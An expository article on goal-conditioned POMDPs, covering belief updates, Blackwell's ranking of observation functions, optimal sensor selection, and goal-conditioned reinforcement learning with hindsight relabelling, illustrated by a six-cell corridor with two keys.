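# Goal-Conditioned POMDPs: Agents with Different Goals and Different Views of the Same World

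## States, observations, beliefs and goals

A goal-conditioned partially observable Markov decision process, or goal-conditioned POMDP, is a mathematical model of agents that share an environment but have different goals and different views of it. An agent is anything that chooses one action after another, such as a robot, a program or a person. The model combines two older ideas. In the 1960s, control theorists and operations researchers worked out how to act well without seeing everything that matters. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, later added the idea that one agent can have many goals.

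*Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example, a grid of cells with keys and doors in four colours, where each door opens only with the key of its colour. One agent might have the goal of opening the green door and see a square of three by three cells in front of it, while another has the goal of opening the blue door and sees five by five. The paper describes an agent only by its goal and its observation function, the rule that determines what the agent sees in each situation. If both agents make exactly the same moves, the one with the wider view may learn where the blue key is while the other does not. If the moves end with the green door open, only the agent with the green goal receives a reward. An agent can therefore learn more than another without receiving more reward. The two agents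 need not be in the grid at the same time, and neither has to consider the other's choices, so this is not a game in the sense of game theory.

### Markov decision processes

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the agent sees everything. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, an article that set out the operations-research theory for AI researchers, define a Markov decision process (MDP) by four items:

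- a set S of states, where a state is a full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that the environment ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a), the number the agent can expect to earn at once for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state s and action a, not on anything earlier. Such a reward is called a Markov reward. Some papers also let the reward depend on the next state. This makes little difference, because averaging over the possible next states gives a function of s and a.

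The agent tries to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the sum. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the expected sum also equals the expected total undiscounted reward when the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP a rule from states to actions is enough, and an agent that also consults the past can do no better. The value V* of a state, meaning the most an agent can expect to collect from there on, satisfies

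V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ].

An agent that knows V* acts optimally by picking, in each state, an action that attains the maximum.

### When the agent cannot see the state

*A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) takes an older picture of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads and adds fog over the pond. The frog no longer knows which pad it is on, though it can gather some information before it jumps. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′.

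Papers define the observation function differently. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, let the observation depend on the state alone, and note that this loses no generality, because the last action can always be included in the state. Grislain and colleagues use a deterministic function, so each state produces exactly one observation. This suits an agent with a limited field of view, but a thermometer that sometimes comes loose needs a random observation function. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, still takes the POMDP as the natural formal description of an agent and its environment.

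An agent that cannot see the state has to use its past observations and actions to choose as well as possible. A simpler agent reacts only to its latest observation. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot that follows such a rule in an office building does the same thing in every hallway that looks the same. Choosing at random among several actions helps somewhat, because a fixed reaction can trap the robot in a loop. Researchers still study these memoryless policies because they take little computation. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) searches for good ones, while acknowledging that they are in general not optimal.

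### Trajectories and observation histories

"The past" can mean either a trajectory or an observation history. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that occurred, whether or not any agent saw them. An observation history is the sequence of what one agent saw and did. One trajectory can give two agents different observation histories, as in the two views of the key-and-door grid. Different trajectories can also give an agent the same observation history. For example, if an agent in a foggy corridor tries to step east and sees another blank wall, its observation history is the same whether it moved or bumped into the end.

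The literature uses "history" both for sequences of states and actions and for sequences of observations and actions. Grislain and colleagues use the first sense, while Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, use the second. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses both within one chapter, the first for MDPs and the second for POMDPs. Wendland and colleagues make the distinction most clearly by treating the history as the observable part of a trajectory. Confusing the two senses can lead to serious misreadings, especially of rewards defined "on histories", which may depend on events the agent never observed.

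### The belief and how to update it

A belief b is an agent's probability distribution over the states it might be in, given its observation history, where b(s) is the probability of state s. If the agent gets an observation before its first action, it uses Bayes' rule to update its initial distribution on that observation. The agent then updates its belief in two steps after each action and observation.

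Prediction comes first. The agent has taken action a and works out where that may have led:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

Then comes correction. The agent sees o, multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of o in that state, and rescales so that the total is 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b), where Pr(o | a, b) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′).

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If a move would take the agent off the row, it stays where it is. At the start, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It then tries to move east and does not see the goal.

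| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After prediction | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After correction | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The entry 0.067 for cell 1 is the summed probability of two failed moves, one from cell 2 and one from cell 1 itself, where the wall keeps the agent in place. Each has probability 0.1 × 1/3. The correction step sets the goal cell's probability to zero and divides the others by 0.667. After the agent tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although it has seen only blank cells, the agent can infer from its actions and the absence of the goal that it is probably at the east end.

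Without the prediction step, the belief update would be wrong. Correction alone would return 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 after every blank observation, however often the agent moved. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted prediction by accident, and they note that the result is wrong whenever actions change the state. Grislain and colleagues give only the correction step, which is enough for parts of the environment that don't change, such as a key that nobody has touched, but not in general.

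Neither step uses the reward. If two agents start with the same belief, have the same observation function, take the same actions and receive the same observations, they end with the same belief, whatever their goals. An agent's goal affects its beliefs only indirectly, through the actions it chooses, which change what it observes.

### Why the belief is enough

An observation history gets longer with every step, so a policy that has to cover all histories soon becomes unmanageable. The belief stays the same size, with one number per state, and when rewards are Markov, an agent loses nothing by keeping the belief and discarding the history. Lambrechts credits this result to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Monahan credits Striebel with a proof from about the same time that covers a wide class of control problems.

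The argument is short. Suppose an agent with belief b considers action a. Its expected reward now is

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a),

and the rest of the history cannot change this number, because the reward depends on the present state and b already holds the probability of each state. The chance of each possible next observation is Pr(o | a, b), which again depends on the history only through b. The next belief then follows from b, a and o. So the same reasoning covers the next step, and every step after it. If two different histories lead to the same belief, every plan for the future has the same expected reward after either of them.

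This turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP, the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs and which the agent can see completely:

V*(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V*(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the reward ρ looks odd, since the agent seems to earn something merely for believing that it is in a good state. But the update leaves the agent no freedom to believe what it likes. As long as T and O describe the environment correctly, b gives the true probabilities and ρ the true expected reward. With a wrong model that guarantee is gone.

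The belief MDP also accounts for the value of looking before acting, without a special category of "information-gathering" actions. Suppose a prize of 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. If it gives probability p to the left door, its better choice has an expected value equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. That is 0.5 when the agent has no idea where the prize is and 1 when it is certain, so a glance that reveals the location is worth up to 0.5. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved the general form of this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, building on Sondik's 1971 thesis, which Monahan credits as the first work to overcome the computational difficulties. With finitely many steps left, any fixed plan has some value in each state, and its value under a belief b is the average of those values weighted by b, which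 is a linear function of b. The agent takes the best plan, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is bowl-shaped, low in the middle where the agent is unsure and high at the edges.

Exact planning is hard because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. A plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, so with only two actions and two observations there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Many of these plans are never the best choice and can be discarded, but the exact problem remains very hard for finite horizons, and no algorithm solves every infinite-horizon case. An agent may also be unable to compute its belief, because the update sums over all states at each step and requires T and O, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not have. Wendland and colleagues add that observation histories alone do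 not, in general, determine the observation function. So deep reinforcement learning usually trains a neural network to compress the observation history into a vector, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

According to Sinha and Mahajan, such a summary is as good as the belief if, together with the next action, it determines both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. The belief meets both conditions when rewards are Markov. The last few observations, which many programs use instead, often do not. If the reward depends on what happened earlier, a belief about the present state may not determine the expected reward.

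Language-model agents usually work from a text log of everything they have done and seen. Chattopadhayay and Halder observe that two logs can lead to the same belief but produce different actions because their wording differs. They therefore computed the belief in a separate program and gave it to the language model instead of the log. On a small standard POMDP and a simulated network attack, this improved returns and made the agent's decisions more consistent. However, their program was given the correct T and O from the start, and these are known in few real tasks.

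### A corridor with two keys

The later definitions can be checked by hand on a small example. A corridor has six cells, numbered 1 to 6. A red key and a blue key lie in two different cells among 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible placements, all equally likely. The agent starts in cell 1. It sees its own cell and the next r cells, including the colour of any key in them, where r is its sight range. Papers on grid environments call the visible area the receptive field.

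A state consists of the agent's cell and the placement of both keys. The observation function is deterministic. For example, an agent in cell 2 with sight range r = 2 sees only cells 2, 3 and 4. The agent always knows its own cell, so it is uncertain only about which of the 12 placements is correct, and its belief before any observation gives each a probability of 1/12. As long as the keys stay still, the prediction step changes only the agent's position. The correction step rules out every placement that conflicts with what the agent sees and rescales the probabilities of the others to sum to 1. One agent's goal may be the red key and another's the blue, and their sight ranges may be the same or different.

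## From 1951: what two observers learn from one trajectory

A deterministic observation function groups states by the observation they produce. An agent that sees observation o knows only that the true state is in the group that produces o. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) writes this group as obs⁻¹(o). Every state produces exactly one observation, so the groups form a partition, meaning that they don't overlap and together cover all the states.

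Partitions give a simple way to compare what two agents know. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls one partition a refinement of another if every group in the first lies inside a group in the second. The agent with the finer partition knows at least as much in every state. Often neither partition refines the other, because each agent can distinguish states that the other cannot.

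Each observation an agent makes along a trajectory rules out the states outside that observation's group. In the corridor, where the keys stay still, the remaining key placements are those that fit everything the agent has seen so far.

### One walk, three agents

Suppose the red key is in cell 5 and the blue key is in cell 6. Three agents walk from cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3 and look ahead from each cell. The first has sight range 1 and the second has sight range 2. The third also has sight range 2 but is colour-blind, so it sees that a cell holds a key but not the key's colour.

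The table gives the number of placements each agent still considers possible and the remaining uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a belief b is −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s). For n equally likely placements this is log₂ n, so a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

| Agent | After looking from cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 | 12 (3.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) | 2 (1 bit) |
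| Range 2 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Range 2, colour-blind | 6 (2.58 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) |

From cell 1 the range-1 agent sees only cells 1 and 2, which never hold a key, so it learns nothing. From cell 2 it sees that cell 3 is empty, so the keys must be in two of the cells 4, 5 and 6, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 placements. From cell 3 it sees that cell 4 is empty too, so the keys are in cells 5 and 6, in either order.

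The range-2 agent is one step ahead throughout. From cell 3 it sees the red key in cell 5 and can infer that the blue key is in cell 6. The colour-blind agent also sees a key in cell 5 and infers that the other is in cell 6, but it has no way to tell which is which. It ends with the same belief as the range-1 agent, probability 1/2 for each order, although the range-1 agent has not seen a key.

### The goal decides whether the difference matters

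Suppose each agent must name the cell of the red key and earns 1 if it is right. The range-2 agent succeeds with probability 1, while the other two must guess between cells 5 and 6 and succeed with probability 1/2. If the goal is instead to name a cell that holds either key, all three agents succeed with certainty. The range-2 agent's extra bit therefore raises its expected reward by 1/2 under the first goal and by nothing under the second.

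These figures hold for a single placement. A designer who has to choose a sensor before knowing where the keys are needs the average over all 12 placements, still for the walk 1, 2, 3:

| | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 2, colour-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the red key's cell | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Name a cell with either key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Name both cells that hold keys, in any order | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
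| Average remaining uncertainty | 5/6 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first entry can be checked by counting placements. The range-1 agent sees the red key when that key is in cell 3 or 4, which happens in 6 of the 12 placements. In the other 6 it guesses between cells 5 and 6 and is right in 3, so it succeeds in 9 placements overall. When asked for both cells, it is sure only if the keys are in 3 and 4 or in 5 and 6, which covers 4 placements. In the remaining 8 it sees one key and must guess where the other is.

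### Blackwell's theorem

The range-2 agent does at least as well as the others on all three goals in the table, but checking every possible goal is harder because there are infinitely many. In general, one source of information is more informative than another if an agent can expect at least as much reward from it in every decision problem. Kim and Obara (2024), in *Weighted Garbling*, trace this definition to Bohnenblust and colleagues in 1949. A decision problem here consists of an initial belief, a set of actions and a reward for each action in each state. The agent makes one observation and then chooses one action.

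In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell linked this definition to a condition that can be checked with a finite calculation. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, credit Sherman and Stein with the proof for finitely many states and observations, the case that matters here.

Take two observation functions O and O′ for the same states, and write O(o | s) for the probability of observing o in state s. O′ is a garbling of O if there are probabilities γ(o′ | o) such that, for every state s and every observation o′,

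O′(o′ | s) = Σₒ γ(o′ | o) O(o | s).

O′ is a garbling of O if a machine that receives o and knows nothing else about the state could produce o′ by adding noise. By Blackwell's theorem, O is at least as good as O′ in every decision problem exactly when O′ is a garbling of O. One can test whether O′ is a garbling by looking for numbers γ that solve a set of linear equations and inequalities.

One direction has a short proof. Let α′ be the best rule for the agent with O′, where α′(a | o′) is the probability that it takes action a after seeing o′. The agent with O can copy this rule. When it sees o, it draws an o′ at random with the probabilities γ(o′ | o) and then acts as α′ prescribes. In state s, it takes action a with probability

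Σₒ O(o | s) Σₒ′ γ(o′ | o) α′(a | o′) = Σₒ′ O′(o′ | s) α′(a | o′),

which is exactly the probability with which the other agent takes it. So both have the same expected reward, whatever the rewards and the initial belief are. The agent with O may have a still better rule, but it never has to settle for less.

The other direction is harder, and its proof constructs a goal. Suppose that O′ is not a garbling of O, and let the available actions be reports of the form "I saw o′". An agent with O′ can report what it saw. An agent with O cannot match the resulting probabilities of each report in each state, because any rule that matched them would be a garbling γ that turns O into O′, and we assumed that none exists. The probabilities that the agent with O can achieve form a closed convex set, so a flat surface separates that set from the probabilities that the agent with O′ achieves. The coefficients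 of this surface, one for each action in each state, can serve as rewards that earn the agent with O′ strictly more than the agent with O. Liang gives this argument in full, following a 2019 proof by de Oliveira.

If both observation functions are deterministic, the only way to garble one into the other is to merge groups, so the theorem reduces to refinement. The range-2 agent can get the range-1 agent's view by ignoring the farthest cell it sees, or the colour-blind agent's view by ignoring colours. It therefore does at least as well as either of them on every goal.

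"At least as well" allows for ties, even when one agent clearly knows more. In an example from Liang, an agent must guess which of two equally likely states holds, using a sensor that is right with probability 3/4. A second, independent reading doesn't improve its chance of guessing correctly. The two readings agree with probability 5/8, in which case the agent is right with probability 9/10. If they disagree, it is right with probability 1/2, so its overall chance is still 3/4. The second reading does help if the agent may decline to guess and receives a reward of 1 for a right guess and −4 for a wrong one. With one reading, it should decline and receive nothing. With two, it can guess only when they agree, for an expected reward of 5/8 × (0.9 − 0.4), or about 0.31.

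### Two agents without a ranking

Now the red key is in cell 4 and the blue key is in cell 6, and the walk is the same as before. From cell 3 the range-1 agent sees the red key in cell 4 and knows that the blue key is in cell 5 or 6. The colour-blind agent knows that the keys are in cells 4 and 6 but not which key is in which cell. Both agents have two possible placements left, and so one bit of uncertainty. But the range-1 agent is certain when asked for the red key and has to guess when asked for both cells that hold keys, while the reverse is true of the colour-blind agent.

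By Blackwell's theorem, neither observation function is then a garbling of the other, and no ranking of the two can hold for all goals. If the two agents pooled their knowledge, only one placement would remain possible, red in 4 and blue in 6. With red in 5 and blue in 6, pooling would not have helped, because both agents were uncertain about the same thing.

Pairs like this are common. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes two sensors for two equally likely states. The first sensor is always right in the first state and wrong 10% of the time in the second, and the second sensor is the reverse. If a correct decision is worth 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, the first sensor yields 1.45 on average and the second 1.40. Swapping the two values reverses the order. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a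 POMDP* (2018) gives another example, in which one sensor is more accurate in the middle of a range of states and the other is more accurate at the two ends.

Counting bits ranks any two sensors, but the ranking can be wrong for a particular goal. Averaged over all 12 placements, the range-1 agent has 5/6 of a bit of uncertainty left and the colour-blind agent has 1 bit, yet the range-1 agent is worse at naming both cells. Rauh and colleagues show that even when one sensor supplies more bits than another under every possible initial belief, there can be a decision problem in which it yields less reward. A sensor's value depends on how much of its information bears on the choice the agent has to make.

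A designer also cannot always find the least informative sensor that is at least as good as two given ones. Bertschinger and Rauh show that such a sensor always exists when there are only two states, but may not exist when there are three or more.

### When the agent keeps acting

Blackwell's decision maker observes once and acts once, while an agent in a POMDP observes and acts repeatedly, and its actions change what it sees next. The copying argument still works. At every step, the agent with the better observation function garbles its observation, stores the result, and does what the other agent would do after the stored sequence. The resulting states and actions have the same probabilities as they would for the other agent, so the expected reward is the same too, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The agent with the worse observation function cannot copy the better one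 this way, which is a problem for a learner that sees less than the agent it imitates.

*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) states the result for POMDPs with costs, where lower is better. If one observation function is a garbling of another, the optimal expected cost with the garbled observations is at least as high from every starting belief. This is useful because computing either optimal cost is usually infeasible, while checking for a garbling is easy. The two POMDPs must have the same transition probabilities, costs and discount. Each agent must also follow its own optimal policy, because a badly trained agent with the original observations can do worse than a well-trained agent with the garbled ones.

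More time can make up for a poorer view, but not always. If the range-1 agent takes one more step, to cell 4, it sees cell 5 and always knows the whole placement. The colour-blind agent can walk to the end of the corridor and back without learning the colours. With a limit of two moves, the colour-blind agent is better at naming both cells, but with three moves and no penalty for walking, the range-1 agent is at least as good at answering any question about the keys.

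Kim and Obara prove a general result about how patience affects the value of a sensor. For example, one sensor might give the right answer 80% of the time, while another returns nothing half the time and is otherwise right 90% of the time. Neither is a garbling of the other. For a single guess between two equally likely states, the first is better, succeeding 80% of the time against 70%. But suppose the hidden state changes at random and the agent can use its sensor many times before making one final choice. If the deadline is far enough away, and under a mild condition on the initial belief, the second sensor is at least as good for every goal, because the agent can wait for a run of informative readings.

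### Where the ranking breaks down

A better sensor may cost more to use, and then the condition of equal costs fails. In an application to radar and other active sensing, Krishnamurthy lets the agent choose at each step between a low-resolution and a high-resolution mode. If the high-resolution mode has the lower immediate cost at the current belief, choosing it is optimal, and the agent can know this without solving the rest of the problem. If it costs more, the agent has to weigh the extra cost against the value of the information, and the ranking alone does not determine the choice. When an observation costs nothing, an optimal policy always takes an informative one, according to *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019), a paper on the inspection of structures.

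The noise also must not depend on the state. Suppose a lamp above the range-1 agent flickers only when the blue key is in cell 6. The flicker makes the picture worse, but it also reveals that the key is in cell 6. Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, calls Blackwell dominance "quite finicky" and shows that the proof fails once the added noise depends on the state as well as on the better observation.

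Noise added to a sensor's reading can never improve it, but disturbing the state before the sensor reads it sometimes can. Rauh and colleagues construct an example with three states, whose probabilities are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The agent earns 1 for taking action A in the second state or action B in the third, and nothing otherwise. The sensor always reads "low" in the first state and "high" in the third. In the second it reads "high" two times out of three, so it usually gives the same reading as in the third. The agent's best expected reward is 3/8.

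If we now scramble the first two states before the sensor reads them, the sensor receives one of the two at random, whichever is the true state. It then reads "low" two times out of three in both states. The agent takes action A after "low" and action B after "high", and its expected reward rises to 1/2. The scrambling destroys information, but it also moves some of the sensor's errors from the second state, where they reduce the reward, to the first, where they have no effect.

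A weaker ranking can sometimes compare sensors that Blackwell's cannot. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (2019) gives examples of noisy sensors that are not garblings of each other but can be ranked by integral precision dominance, under further assumptions about the sensors.

When two agents act together, even garbling their observations can help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI system that each see only part of the situation, where the human can switch the AI off. In optimal play, better observations lead to better results if the worse ones are a coordinated garbling of them, which roughly means that each player blurs its own observation, perhaps using shared coin tosses. An arbitrary joint garbling can raise the expected payoff, because it may mix the two observations and so give one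 player information that only the other had.

### Which observations an agent needs

Blackwell's theorem takes two observation functions as given and considers all goals. Konsta and colleagues instead fix the goal and look for an observation function that is good enough. Their optimal observability problem starts from an MDP with a cost for each step, a budget B and a threshold τ. The problem is to decide whether the states can be sorted into at most B groups so that some policy reaches the goal at an expected cost of at most τ. The agent always recognises the goal, which does not count towards the budget.

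One of their examples is a row of five cells with the goal in the middle. The agent starts in one of the other four cells, each with equal probability, and moves left or right. If every move succeeds, an agent that sees everything needs 1.5 steps on average. Suppose the budget allows two groups. If the observation tells the agent which side of the goal it is on, it still needs only 1.5 steps. If the observation tells it the distance to the goal instead, the agent is much worse off:

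- An agent with no memory and a fixed action for each observation never arrives from some of the cells, because it does the same thing on both sides of the goal.
- An agent with no memory that tosses a coin at each step needs 5 steps on average.
- An agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions needs 2.25, since after one move it can work out which side it is on.

Both ways of sorting produce two groups of two cells, so the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty either way. Only sorting by side separates the cells that require different actions.

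For memoryless agents with fixed actions, the smallest budget that allows optimal performance is therefore the smallest number of different actions that an optimal policy can use. Under a policy that uses this few actions, all the states that call for the same action can be put into one group, and the agent only needs to know which group its state is in.

A designer cannot always sort states at will, because sensors come in fixed types. Konsta and colleagues also study a variant called the sensor selection problem, in which the designer decides which cells get a sensor. A sensor reveals the agent's exact cell, and all cells without one look alike. On a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, an agent that sees everything needs 2.25 steps on average. An agent with only two sensors can match this if they are in the two cells above the goal. It goes right when it detects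 no sensor and down when it does. If the sensors are in the top middle and top right cells instead, the best average is 2.75.

The optimal observability problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Konsta and colleagues prove this by reduction from the undecidable problem of whether a given POMDP has a policy with an expected cost below a threshold. They attach a label to every action so that only the original observation function can work. Solving the observability problem would then also solve the policy problem.

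The difficulty comes from policies with unlimited memory. For deterministic memoryless policies, the problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no fast method is known for finding one. If memoryless policies can also choose actions at random, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. An algorithm can still decide this, using computer memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

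Later work has made the decidable cases more practical. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) breaks the POMDP into parts to identify promising observation functions. It reports solving problems three orders of magnitude larger and improving running time by five orders of magnitude. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats a neighbouring problem in which each sensor has a price and may be noisy, and the designer wants the most reward within a fixed budget. In all these problems the designer chooses once, before the agent starts. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) studies which variables of a state an agent can safely ignore, and leaves open how hard the problem becomes when that choice may depend on what has happened so far.

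A designer planning for several goals may need a finer partition than any one goal requires. Suppose the cells of the row are numbered 1 to 5, and the agent's goal is sometimes cell 2 and sometimes cell 4. Two groups are enough for either goal alone. To reach cell 2, the agent must go right from cell 1 and left from cell 3. To reach cell 4, it must go right from cell 3 and left from cell 5. A memoryless agent that takes the shortest route to both goals therefore has to tell cells 1, 3 and 5 apart, which takes three groups.

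## From 1993: one environment, many goals

In the row of five cells, an agent whose goal is sometimes cell 2 and sometimes cell 4 has to know which goal applies before it can choose a move. Training a separate agent for each goal would require each one to learn from scratch how the cells connect. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) instead uses a single program, DG-learning, to learn the value of every state for every goal. The program takes the goal as an input that can change over time. In an artificial environment with random transitions, it did better than Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state but does not use what different goals have in common.

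A table with an entry for every state and goal quickly gets very large. Kaelbling's next algorithm divided the environment into regions, each with a landmark at its centre. The survey chapter *Hierarchical Distance to Goal* compares this algorithm to navigation in a harbour. Few programs store such tables today, but the goal is still an input.

### The goal-conditioned Markov decision process

A goal-conditioned Markov decision process has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount of an ordinary MDP, together with:

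- a set G of goals;
- a goal distribution p(g), the probability that the agent starts a run with goal g;
- a reward R(s, a, g), which depends on the goal as well as on the state and the action.

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action in state s when the goal is g. The agent tries to maximize

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, g) ],

where the average is over goals, starting states, actions and transitions. The transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) do not depend on the goal. The same action in the same state has the same consequences whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

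Papers differ in what they count as a goal. In *ViSA* (2026), a goal is a set of states. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a yes-or-no test on the state, such as whether a box is close enough to a target point. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a function that maps each state to the goal it achieves. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) allows any reward function, so one state can satisfy many goals. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes chemical plants, where the goal may be a target value for some quantity and one policy can serve many targets. All these rewards are Markov, which excludes goals that require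 the agent to remember what it has done, such as picking up the red key before the blue one.

The theory of ordinary MDPs still applies, because a goal-conditioned MDP is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (s, g). *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on training robots, takes this view. The transition probabilities for pairs are

T̃((s, g), a, (s′, g′)) = T(s, a, s′) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise.

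So the state changes as before and the goal never changes. The corridor with two keys has 6 × 12 = 72 states, which makes 144 pairs if the goal can be either key. No action leads from a pair with the red goal to a pair with the blue one, so the optimal values satisfy the usual equation for each goal separately:

V*(s, g) = maxₐ [ R(s, a, g) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′, g) ].

The best policy for the red key therefore doesn't depend on how often the agent has to fetch the blue one. The goal distribution matters only if the agent can't do its best on every goal, for instance because its neural network is so small that getting better at some goals makes it worse at others.

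### Values for goals the agent has never tried

A table has no useful entry for a goal not seen in training. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network V(s, g; θ), whose weights θ are shared across all states and goals. An earlier system, Horde, had learned many value functions at once from the same experience, but it learned each one separately and so could not exploit similarities between goals.

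The values form a table with one row per state and one column per goal, and training supplies only some of the entries. Schaul and colleagues approximated the table by V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g), where φ(s) and ψ(g) are short lists of numbers. They then trained one network to compute φ(s) from the state and another to compute ψ(g) from the goal, which was about ten times faster than training everything at once. The approximation works because two neighbouring cells in the environment are about equally hard to reach from most places, so their columns in the table are similar.

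In a small maze with deadly lava, the networks learned from a random half of the possible goals and also gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, they learned from goals in three rooms and could then direct the agent to goals in the fourth. This second test is harder, and success depended on describing states and goals by the same features. The agent had already visited the fourth room on its way to other goals, so what the network had learned about those cells as states carried over to them as goals.

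### One trajectory under many goals

Suppose the red key is in cell 5 of the corridor and the blue key is in cell 6. An agent that can see everything sets out from cell 1 for the blue key, but its run ends in cell 5. It earns 1 on the step that first takes it into the goal cell and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The same walk has a different value under each goal:

| Goal | Step on which the agent arrives | Discounted reward |
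|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The red key's cell | 4 | 0.729 |
| The blue key's cell | never | 0 |

The agent failed at its own goal, but it also produced a correct demonstration of how to reach the red key. Relabelling means replacing the goal g in the record with another goal g′ and recomputing the rewards from R(s, a, g′). To see why this is legitimate, write out the probability of the trajectory from a given starting state:

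Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g) T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The goal appears only in the policy, so a recorded transition is evidence about what the action does, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. However, an agent pursuing g′ might have chosen other actions. Relabelling therefore requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. The program must also compute the reward for the new goal, which is a problem if the goal concerns something the agent never saw.

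Andrychowicz and colleagues built their method, hindsight experience replay, on this idea. They compare it to a hockey player who misses the net to the right and concludes that the shot would have scored if the net had been further right. The program stores each transition under the original goal and again under other goals. In the simplest version, the only other goal is the state in which the run ended. This helps most when rewards are sparse, because an agent that never reaches its goal sees the same reward on every step and has nothing to learn from.

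The simplest test by Andrychowicz and colleagues uses a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until the string matches a target. At n = 40 there are about a trillion strings, so random flipping almost never finds the target. A standard deep-learning version of Q-learning solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily solved it up to 50. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift objects to a target, rewarding it only for success. Relabelling was crucial to this training, and the policies also worked on a physical robot. Training on many goals could even be easier than training on one, so the method may be useful even to a designer who cares about only one goal.

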